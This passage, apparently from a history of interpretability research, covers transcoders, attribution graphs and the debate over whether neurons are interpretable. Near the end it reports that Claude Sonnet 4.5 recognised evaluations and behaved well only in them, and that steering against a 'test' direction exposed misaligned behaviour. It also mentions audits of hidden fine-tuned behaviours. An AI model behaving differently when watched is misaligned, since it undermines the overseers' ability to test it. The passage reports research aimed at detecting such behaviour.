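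Dunefsky and colleagues instead replaced the MLP block, the part that made the slopes depend on the text, with a transcoder. Each feature i has an activation fᵢ, an encoder vector eᵢ and a direction dᵢ, as in an SAE, but the features add up to the block's output instead of its input. The nodes are now transcoder features. If feature s feeds feature t in a later layer at the same token, the edge through the residual stream is

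> edge = fₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

Only fₛ depends on the text. The second factor comes from the transcoders' weights, so a researcher can learn something about a feature from its connections without reading any examples that activate it. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), published a month earlier, also used transcoders to make the path through the MLP blocks linear.

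### Anthropic's replacement model

In March 2025, Anthropic applied transcoders to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used it to investigate particular behaviours.

Researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and ordinary transcoders represent each step separately. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the path to features in the first layer.

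Replacing every MLP block with the transcoder's predictions gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.

That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model separately for each prompt:

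1. Run the original model and record its activations.
2. At every layer and token, add an error node that makes up the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.
3. Fix all attention weights and normalisation factors at their recorded values.

The corrected model necessarily gives the original's output on that prompt. Freezing the attention weights also makes the direct effects between features linear, so researchers can draw an *attribution graph* in which

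> edge = activation of the source feature × connection weight

The connection weight adds up all the direct routes from one feature to the other, through the residual stream and through attention heads. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 5, and a head at a later token gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.8. If the head would add 0.5 to the input of a "Texas" feature for each unit of "Dallas" at full attention, the connection weight is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The edge is then 5 × 0.4 = 2. If a "state" feature adds another 0.7 and an error node subtracts 0.2, the "Texas" feature receives 2.5 in total. Its activation is 2.5 if that is above its threshold, and 0 otherwise. (These numbers are invented.)

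Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's share of the influence on the output, over all paths and ignoring signs. If "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to a "say Austin" feature, which supplies 50% of the input to the "Austin" logit, that path gives "Texas" a share of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, which typically leaves one in ten nodes and about one in 500 edges. Researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes". Because this is laborious, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate part of it.

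### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. The earlier experiment with Kobe Bryant and Sacramento couldn't settle this kind of question because all its features came from one layer.

In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" promote features for naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features both promote "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

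Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain.

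Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is built into the method. The researchers kept the attention weights frozen during these tests, so suppressing a feature almost has to weaken the features it directly feeds. Effects further along, especially on the final answer, are better evidence. The researchers often had to push features below zero to change the answer, and they usually reported the range of layers where the effect was largest.

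Ameisen and colleagues ran more systematic tests on the research model. For 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the two models responded in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Graphs are therefore more reliable for short stretches of computation than for long ones.

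Another example involved a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

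### The other three-quarters of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and they thought they had explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing even in those examples.

Each graph explains one output token on one prompt. It can show how Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, but not how Haiku adds numbers in general. In a joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations point out that this can hide an algorithm's overall structure. Other research had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but the graphs showed many separate features for particular combinations of digits. The review also lists prompts of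 thousands of tokens or more as an unsolved problem.

Error nodes sometimes hide the important part of a computation. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" had separate paths from "Michael Jordan" and from "sport", much as Chughtai and colleagues had found in Pythia. But the researchers grouped a mixture of features at "Jordan", some of them polysemantic, into a single supernode, which left unexplained the same lookup that Nanda's team had failed to explain.

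The graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter as much as active ones. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless features for a familiar name suppress them. When Haiku makes up an answer, the reason may be that these features were inactive, but the graph wouldn't show them. The researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

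### Why did the head look there?

Freezing the attention weights leaves the most serious gap. In the invented example above, the head gave "Dallas" a weight of 0.8, and that number is fixed in the graph. The graph shows what the head moved (the OV circuit) but not why it attended to that token (the QK circuit).

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph showed only that the answer came from the earlier "Sally". Anthropic's 2021 analysis of induction heads had explained this behaviour better, and Ameisen and colleagues conceded that their method could be seen as a regression here. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but didn't show how Haiku identified option B, 1945, as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many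 prompts on which this problem made the graphs "essentially useless".

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, tried to fill the gap. A head's score for a pair of tokens depends on the residual stream at both. If each stream is written as a sum of SAE features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

> score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀ QK dⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

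Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i at the token doing the attending, gⱼ is the activation of feature j at the token it might attend to, and the d's are the features' directions. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the last factor is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Since a softmax follows, this multiplies the second token's attention weight relative to every other token's by e³, or about 20.

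Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads were responsible for each edge. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with the distance. The researchers therefore returned to SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and never passes through a chain of heads. This made effects through the MLP blocks nonlinear, a problem that transcoders had solved.

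In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads at the second "Aunt" attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching first names with the titles before them. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only from the calculation of where 3% to 10% of the heads attend. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. On the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the correct option, and moving those features to another option changed Haiku's answer.

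Haiku says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they did not. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to turn "yes" into "no". These heads also seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected Haiku to recall "yellow" and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

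Kamath and colleagues could not work out in detail how the "correct answer" features arise, because error nodes hid the inputs coming from other tokens. Their method also does not automatically explain why a head ignored other tokens, although softmax makes all the tokens compete for attention. The researchers left open how position affects the Aunt Sally heads and what other properties the banana heads can check.

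Researchers inside and outside Anthropic have continued to study attention. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, built an interactive tool for studying what a head does across many texts.

### Why the graphs spread

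The basic approach existed before 2025, and Anthropic's researchers considered their interactive interface one of their main additions to it. They found the raw graphs of little use on their own. With the interface, on prompts where the method worked, an experienced person could sometimes spot the key mechanism within ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture in an hour or two.

The Dallas and rabbit examples also made good stories, because readers can follow them without knowing what a transcoder is and the interventions clearly change the model's output. But researchers chose these examples because they had found something interesting there, and they simplified the graphs by hand to present them.

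In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a library, written by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, for making attribution graphs of open models. People could also make graphs in a browser on Neuronpedia, and had made over 7,000 by the time of the joint review. Several groups reproduced the method, though the review acknowledges that the behaviours they studied in small models were often less exciting than those in Haiku.

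Other researchers have since used transcoder circuits more widely. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses them to study planning, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends them to a model that also takes images. Training transcoders also takes less compute now. With the library *CLT-Forge* (2026), training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with about a billion parameters took 17 hours on eight GPUs.

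### Does the model compute what the graph shows?

The usual scores don't answer this question. *CLT-Forge* reports a replacement score of about 0.8, meaning that roughly 80% of the influence on the output traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that one replacement model, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens in its tests. The paper concludes that poor transcoders can't be the reason it found no circuit for a certain task in that model. That conclusion is too strong, because two models can give the same answers through different steps.

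*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study listed at ICML 2026, built a small network whose correct steps were known. The first layer compares a with b and c with d, and the second checks whether both pairs differ. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any features in the second. It had learned a table from inputs directly to the answer, so its graph left out a step that the network depends on.

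The training penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of the vectors that a feature writes to different layers. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2, whereas four features that each write one such vector have a total of 4. The penalty is therefore lower when one early feature replaces several later ones. Ameisen and colleagues had recognised this risk in the Copenhagen example, where the chain that the cross-layer transcoder removed might be part of how the model works.

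The same study found a possible case in Gemma 2, which has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" at one point in the text. A graph from ordinary transcoders included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Weakening those features changed the prediction to "selling", so they affect the model. The cross-layer graph had no matching features and made the prediction look like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma 2, so this is weaker evidence than the result from the small network.

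Ordinary transcoders also have problems. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured how closely the effect of small input changes on a transcoder's output matches their effect on the MLP block's output. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. Features that closely matched a single neuron reached that score by themselves, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. The other features were also less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

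Piotrowski, who made this criticism, knew the method well, having co-written the public library for making attribution graphs. The comparison covers only small changes, and the other features may still represent concepts that no single neuron does. But the researchers could have used the neurons directly for the part of the block's computation that the transcoder reproduced.

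## The return to neurons, 2025–2026

If a transcoder's best features are copies of single neurons, researchers could skip training one. A circuit traced through the neurons also has no error nodes, because the neurons' contributions add up exactly to the MLP block's output. The usual objection was that such a circuit would have far too many parts.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) thought this objection rested partly on a poor comparison. Earlier studies had compared SAE features with the coordinates of an MLP block's output, which mixes all the neurons together and, unlike the neurons' activations, has no privileged basis.

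To compare the options, Arora and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and the subject–verb agreement sentences from Marks and colleagues' work on sparse feature circuits. A simple pair is "The parents", which needs "are", and "The parent", which needs "is". They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the verb, kept the top ones and set all the others to their averages. The score was

> faithfulness = (m for the circuit − m for nothing) / (m for the model − m for nothing)

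where m is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one, and "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. If m is 4 for the model, 0 for nothing and 3.6 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also tested completeness by doing the reverse, averaging the circuit and keeping the rest, which should bring the score close to 0.

Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. SAE features still did slightly better until Arora and colleagues changed how they ranked the units. The usual method, which took ten backward passes here, averages slopes over several steps, as Dai and colleagues had done for knowledge neurons. A newer method, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It holds the nonlinear parts of the calculation, such as the attention weights, at their values on the given text, then multiplies the change in each neuron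 by the resulting slope. With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which matched the SAEs.

The attention heads kept running throughout, so the 200 neurons do not produce the right verb by themselves. The list of connections between neurons is also much longer than the list of neurons. When Arora and colleagues removed connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

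### Dallas and Austin in neurons

Arora and colleagues then repeated Anthropic's Dallas experiment on the chat version of the same Llama model. Their method picked out 257 neurons. They chose 23 of these whose descriptions, written earlier by another language model, were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder.

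For every group of neurons except "state", multiplying the activations by some number between −4 and 4 changed the model's answer. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron was enough to turn the answer from the capital into the name of the state in most of the 50 questions of this kind that were tested.

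The match with Haiku is less striking than it looks, because the researchers knew the six groups in advance and left out 234 of the 257 neurons. Some of the chosen neurons fit their groups loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron to words ending in "un". But the interventions worked without a learned dictionary, and the single neuron's effect held across many questions. Arora and colleagues conceded that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. RelP also freezes the attention weights, so, like attribution graphs, it cannot show why a head attended to "Dallas".

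### The car and the dogs again

Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* brought the subject to a much larger audience in October 2026. Cammarata had sorted the curve images for the Circuits team and started OpenAI's 2023 project to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. By then at Goodfire, he argued that he and much of the field had misread their best-known evidence.

That evidence included the InceptionV1 circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found it in 2019, thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of those neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example. He now thinks the network was combining features in the ordinary way.

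Storing a feature is pointless if nothing retrieves it, so a missing reader is a serious problem for the old interpretation. Cammarata also has a new explanation for the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news article about the debate, he thinks it responds to a V shape that both share. This is less convincing on its own. A V shape might explain how the neuron came to respond to both, but the pictures generated in 2020 also contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny metal, which a V-shape detector doesn't need.

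Cammarata's better evidence comes from retraining the model. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He retrained it with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. By his count, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

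He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions represented broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one has separate neurons for particular kinds. If networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should instead have had the most confusing neurons. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), a summary of the essay, mentions that layers Cammarata restricted to very few neurons seemed to remain interpretable, and that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of neurons that already existed.

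Cammarata attributes most of what still looks polysemantic to the way neurons grow during training. He followed neurons through training and saw them spread from one pattern to neighbouring ones, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it responded to two unrelated things.

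A determined person can connect almost any two concepts by a chain of small steps, so this explanation would be too easy to apply if researchers had only the finished neuron. They can test it when they have snapshots from training, by checking whether the intermediate steps occurred, as Cammarata did here.

### Poles and the 90% estimate

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron *poles* have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In the 2023 project, about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

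Poles are a consequence of a newer kind of MLP block. In GPT-2, a neuron's activation never goes far below zero. Most recent models use gated neurons, whose activation is a product:

> n = g(x · p) × (x · q)

Here x is the residual stream, and p and q are two vectors fixed by training. The function g is close to zero for very negative numbers and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so the first factor acts as a gate. If x · p is 3, the gate is about 2.9. The activation is then about 5.7 when x · q is 2, and the neuron adds its output vector to the stream. When x · q is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts that vector. If x · p is −3, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation is at most about 0.3 in size for either value of x · q.

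A gated neuron can therefore respond strongly to two different kinds of text, one for each sign. Cammarata treats the two signs as separate poles and asks whether each has one main job. This is sensible because the poles have opposite effects on the stream, but it means the 90% figure is a share of poles rather than neurons. If the poles were independent, both would have one main job in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons, and even in those neurons the two jobs could be unrelated.

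The estimate also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron in the audit activates strongly only on text about the *Titanic*, but it activates weakly on text about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. A strict rater who counted the weak activations too might say that the neuron has several functions.

Researchers can define a strong activation in more than one way. Suppose a neuron exceeds half its maximum on one token in 100,000. A rater who looks only at those tokens might see only references to the *Titanic*. A rater who uses a common kind of cut-off, the top 0.1% of tokens, sees 100 times as many, and nearly all of them are weak activations. Cammarata prefers to judge each neuron's activations relative to its own range. When he considered only strong activations in smaller samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of poles were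 not arbitrary mixtures.

The auditing tool also made mistakes in the other direction. It attributed some unrelated functions to the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting that the next word was "boat". Cammarata warns against relying much on any single score, and says he included one because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

### Testing the descriptions

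In a companion paper from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Tigges and colleagues looked for three possible reasons to give up on neurons: single neurons might have no identifiable role, respond strongly to too many different things, or be impossible to describe well enough to predict their activations.

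Tigges and colleagues first removed the weak activations. For each token, the experts that the router chooses in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.0, that increase would make the right token about 6% less probable on average. The model therefore depends mostly on the strong activations, which are also the easiest for people to describe. Similarly, the curve detectors of 2020 responded strongly to clear curves and weakly to a confusing mixture of inputs.

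To find out how many roles a neuron has, researchers traced which earlier components activated it on each text and which later components used its output. Texts on which the neuron had similar connections form one *mode*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron mainly represents Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. *PURE* (2024) had already separated a neuron's meanings by their circuits, splitting an image-model neuron that responded to both dogs and mazes into two "virtual" neurons.

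Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
- A model predicted the neuron's activation on each token from the description. The researchers removed the neuron and put these predictions in its place. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair.
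- A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easy to pass with a vague description such as "places in the American West", because few random passages mention anything like Colorado. Passing it might not even require a trained model, since a neuron in a random network that happens to respond to one word could be easy to describe and detect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collected cases in which standard methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

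The other two tests are harder to pass with a vague description. The second also partly addresses a 2023 criticism by Jing Huang and colleagues, who found that the concepts in GPT-4's descriptions had little to do with the neurons' causal effects. In this test, the predicted activations replaced the neuron's actual activations inside the model and reproduced most of their effect. Tigges and colleagues still acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

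### What a neuron adds to the stream

Descriptions of neurons had mostly covered the texts that activate them. For an Anthropic fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap studied neurons' outputs instead, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). A neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and they interpreted this vector with the Jacobian lens, a method for translating a model's internal vectors into words.

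One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active in a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and in another about who wrote a Gospel (John). In both cases, the neuron adds "John". Its existing automatic description, which was based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap estimated that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. Researchers had worried that each layer might represent concepts in its own way, as the logit lens's poor results in some models seemed to suggest.

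Third, Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, which fits the failure of Neel Nanda's team to trace athletes' sports to particular neurons. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, whereas Nanda's team had suspected that there was little readable structure to find. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable, but they do not support the 2021 hope that editing a handful of neurons would rewrite the fact.

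The second part of this work, *Using Neurons For Safety Applications*, tested practical uses. It selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the model's computation, without training anything. These neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. SAE features had also done worse than trained classifiers at detection, but SAEs take a lot of computing power to train, while using neurons requires no further training.

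Neurons also make it easy to compare two versions of a model, since each neuron in a fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the original. Two separately trained SAEs would be much harder to compare, because their features differ by chance. Shone and Dunlap used neuron comparisons to help an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through fine-tuning. They also examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

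### Larger models use more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured the effect of removing weak activations in only one model. In the post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group using the pseudonym inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model needed per token.

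In Gemma 3, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which have no experts:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
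| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models start with a lower loss, so 2.9% allows them a smaller absolute increase, which may explain some of this. The count also doesn't measure whether each neuron is readable. But it limits how useful readable neurons can be, because a full account of one predicted token in the largest Gemma 3 model would involve hundreds of thousands of them. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 because they studied only what makes the model choose "are" over "is", and kept everything else at its average. The group at inneratom-ai had the model predict ordinary text with the other neurons set to zero.

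The group also redid the count for Goodfire's own model. Besides the experts that the router chooses, this model has a shared expert that runs on every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. Including the shared expert's neurons raises the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's procedure from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers that share to 12%.

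Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If the router sends similar tokens to the same expert, a neuron in that expert receives only a narrow range of inputs. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens in two such models with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

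### Which texts and which behaviour

The quality of a neuron's description depends on the texts used to produce it. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi's team showed that the same neuron can seem to mean different things in different datasets. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raised a similar doubt about Goodfire's results. People study a model's internals largely to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and explanations that succeed on ordinary text might not work there. The post suggests testing on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safety training, and on prompts with a random pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

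The published circuits are weak evidence on this point, because verb agreement and state capitals are among the most familiar tasks in the field. Shone and Dunlap's audits of fine-tuned models are somewhat stronger evidence, because the behaviour was hidden and the auditor had to find it.

Other researchers objected to the essay's optimism. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Potts's first complaint is fair to the essay, which Cammarata himself calls a working hypothesis, but less fair to the experiments that followed.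 Hilton's point still holds after those experiments, because a list of what each neuron does falls far short of explaining how thousands of them produce an answer.

In a more practical reply to Africa's summary, J Bostock wrote that researchers could now trace circuits in the original network without first training a lot of transcoders.

### What changed after 2023

In 2023, Adam Jermyn could not guess what the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model represented, and OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons mostly scored poorly. Three years later, researchers were describing most of the neurons they looked at. The models, the tools and the standard for saying a neuron has one meaning had all changed.

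The evidence that architecture matters is strongest for images, because Cammarata's modified InceptionV1 kept the original's size and training data. For language models, the claim is mostly conjecture. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons may let a model fit in more features while keeping activations sparse, and they note that a mixture of experts enforces sparsity directly. They did not test the effect of gates by training matching models with and without them. Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because Cammarata also retrained the original InceptionV1 and reinterpreted its neurons, concluding that even the messiest had expanded to cover reasonably related features.

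The tools for describing neurons improved. OpenAI's 2023 procedure had GPT-4 write a description from a sample of texts. For each Llama neuron, Arora and colleagues used the best of 20 candidate descriptions, and Goodfire's agents could run their own experiments.

The standard changed at least as much:

| Study | What the researchers judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | The whole neuron, over its full range of activations | Median score of 0 out of 14 |
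| Cammarata | Each pole, with related offshoots allowed | One main job for about 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Groups of texts that use the same connections | One dominant mode for most neurons |
| Shone and Dunlap | The vector that the neuron adds | Two unrelated concepts in about 1% of cases or fewer |

The "John" neuron meets the last of these standards but not the first. Whether neurons count as a good unit also depends heavily on wording. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the view that many neurons are polysemantic, splits each one's behaviour into separate meanings, and gets descriptions that match the activations better in three open models. Tigges and colleagues also split neurons into parts, but concluded that neurons are a good unit.

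The newer standards are well justified, because what a neuron adds to the stream affects the model, and its weakest activations hardly do. But because the standards changed, the rise from 1.7% to 90% is a poor measure of progress. To separate the causes of the rise, someone would have to apply the same rules to both GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B. The group at inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

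### Readable neurons and a crowded stream

Cammarata's strongest claim is that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and superposition is only one possible reason for it, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. The original hypothesis also didn't imply that every neuron would be a mixture of features. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread acknowledged that features sometimes line up with neurons, and gave the curve detectors as an example.

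The new evidence counts against superposition among the neurons of an MLP block, at least as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out superposition in the residual stream. If every neuron had one distinct meaning in a model with 36,864 neurons and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, the stream would have to hold tens of thousands of meanings in overlapping directions, which is what Elhage and colleagues meant by superposition.

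A researcher who knows what each neuron adds can partly get around this by reading the contributions before they mix. But attention heads also write to the residual stream, and a list of neurons doesn't cover them. Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, doesn't expect neurons to be enough. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he describes MLP blocks as already fairly sparse and tractable, but predicts that researchers will need one kind of tool for the residual stream and another for attention, which would break up the model's weights.

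## Reading whole activations and weights, 2025–2026

Researchers disagreed about whether to study neurons, heads or features, but they agreed that an explanation should be built from a model's parts. Two of the laboratories that did most to promote this approach have since moved much of their effort elsewhere. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI and use whatever method solved them.

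Researchers turned to whole activations and weights partly because earlier methods had disappointed them. The errors of learned dictionaries persisted, and models compensate for disabled parts, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Most methods also struggled with the behaviour that now worries safety researchers, which involves long written reasoning, tools and many steps. Models had also become more interesting to study because they had begun to show hints of scheming and of recognising tests.

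The team also blamed how it had measured progress. It had spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features, but nobody could say how low the error had to be before an SAE became useful. The team learned more from trying SAEs on tasks, where they often did worse than simple probes. It now wants each project to try the simplest methods first and to have a *proxy task*, an objective test on which success would be evidence of progress.

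Its main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release. The rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team computed a direction for "this is a test" from a single pair of prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the rate to about 8%. SAE features did no better than this direction, and the method did not require knowing which heads or neurons recognise a test. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that in such experiments the subtraction might cause some of the bad behaviour as a side effect.

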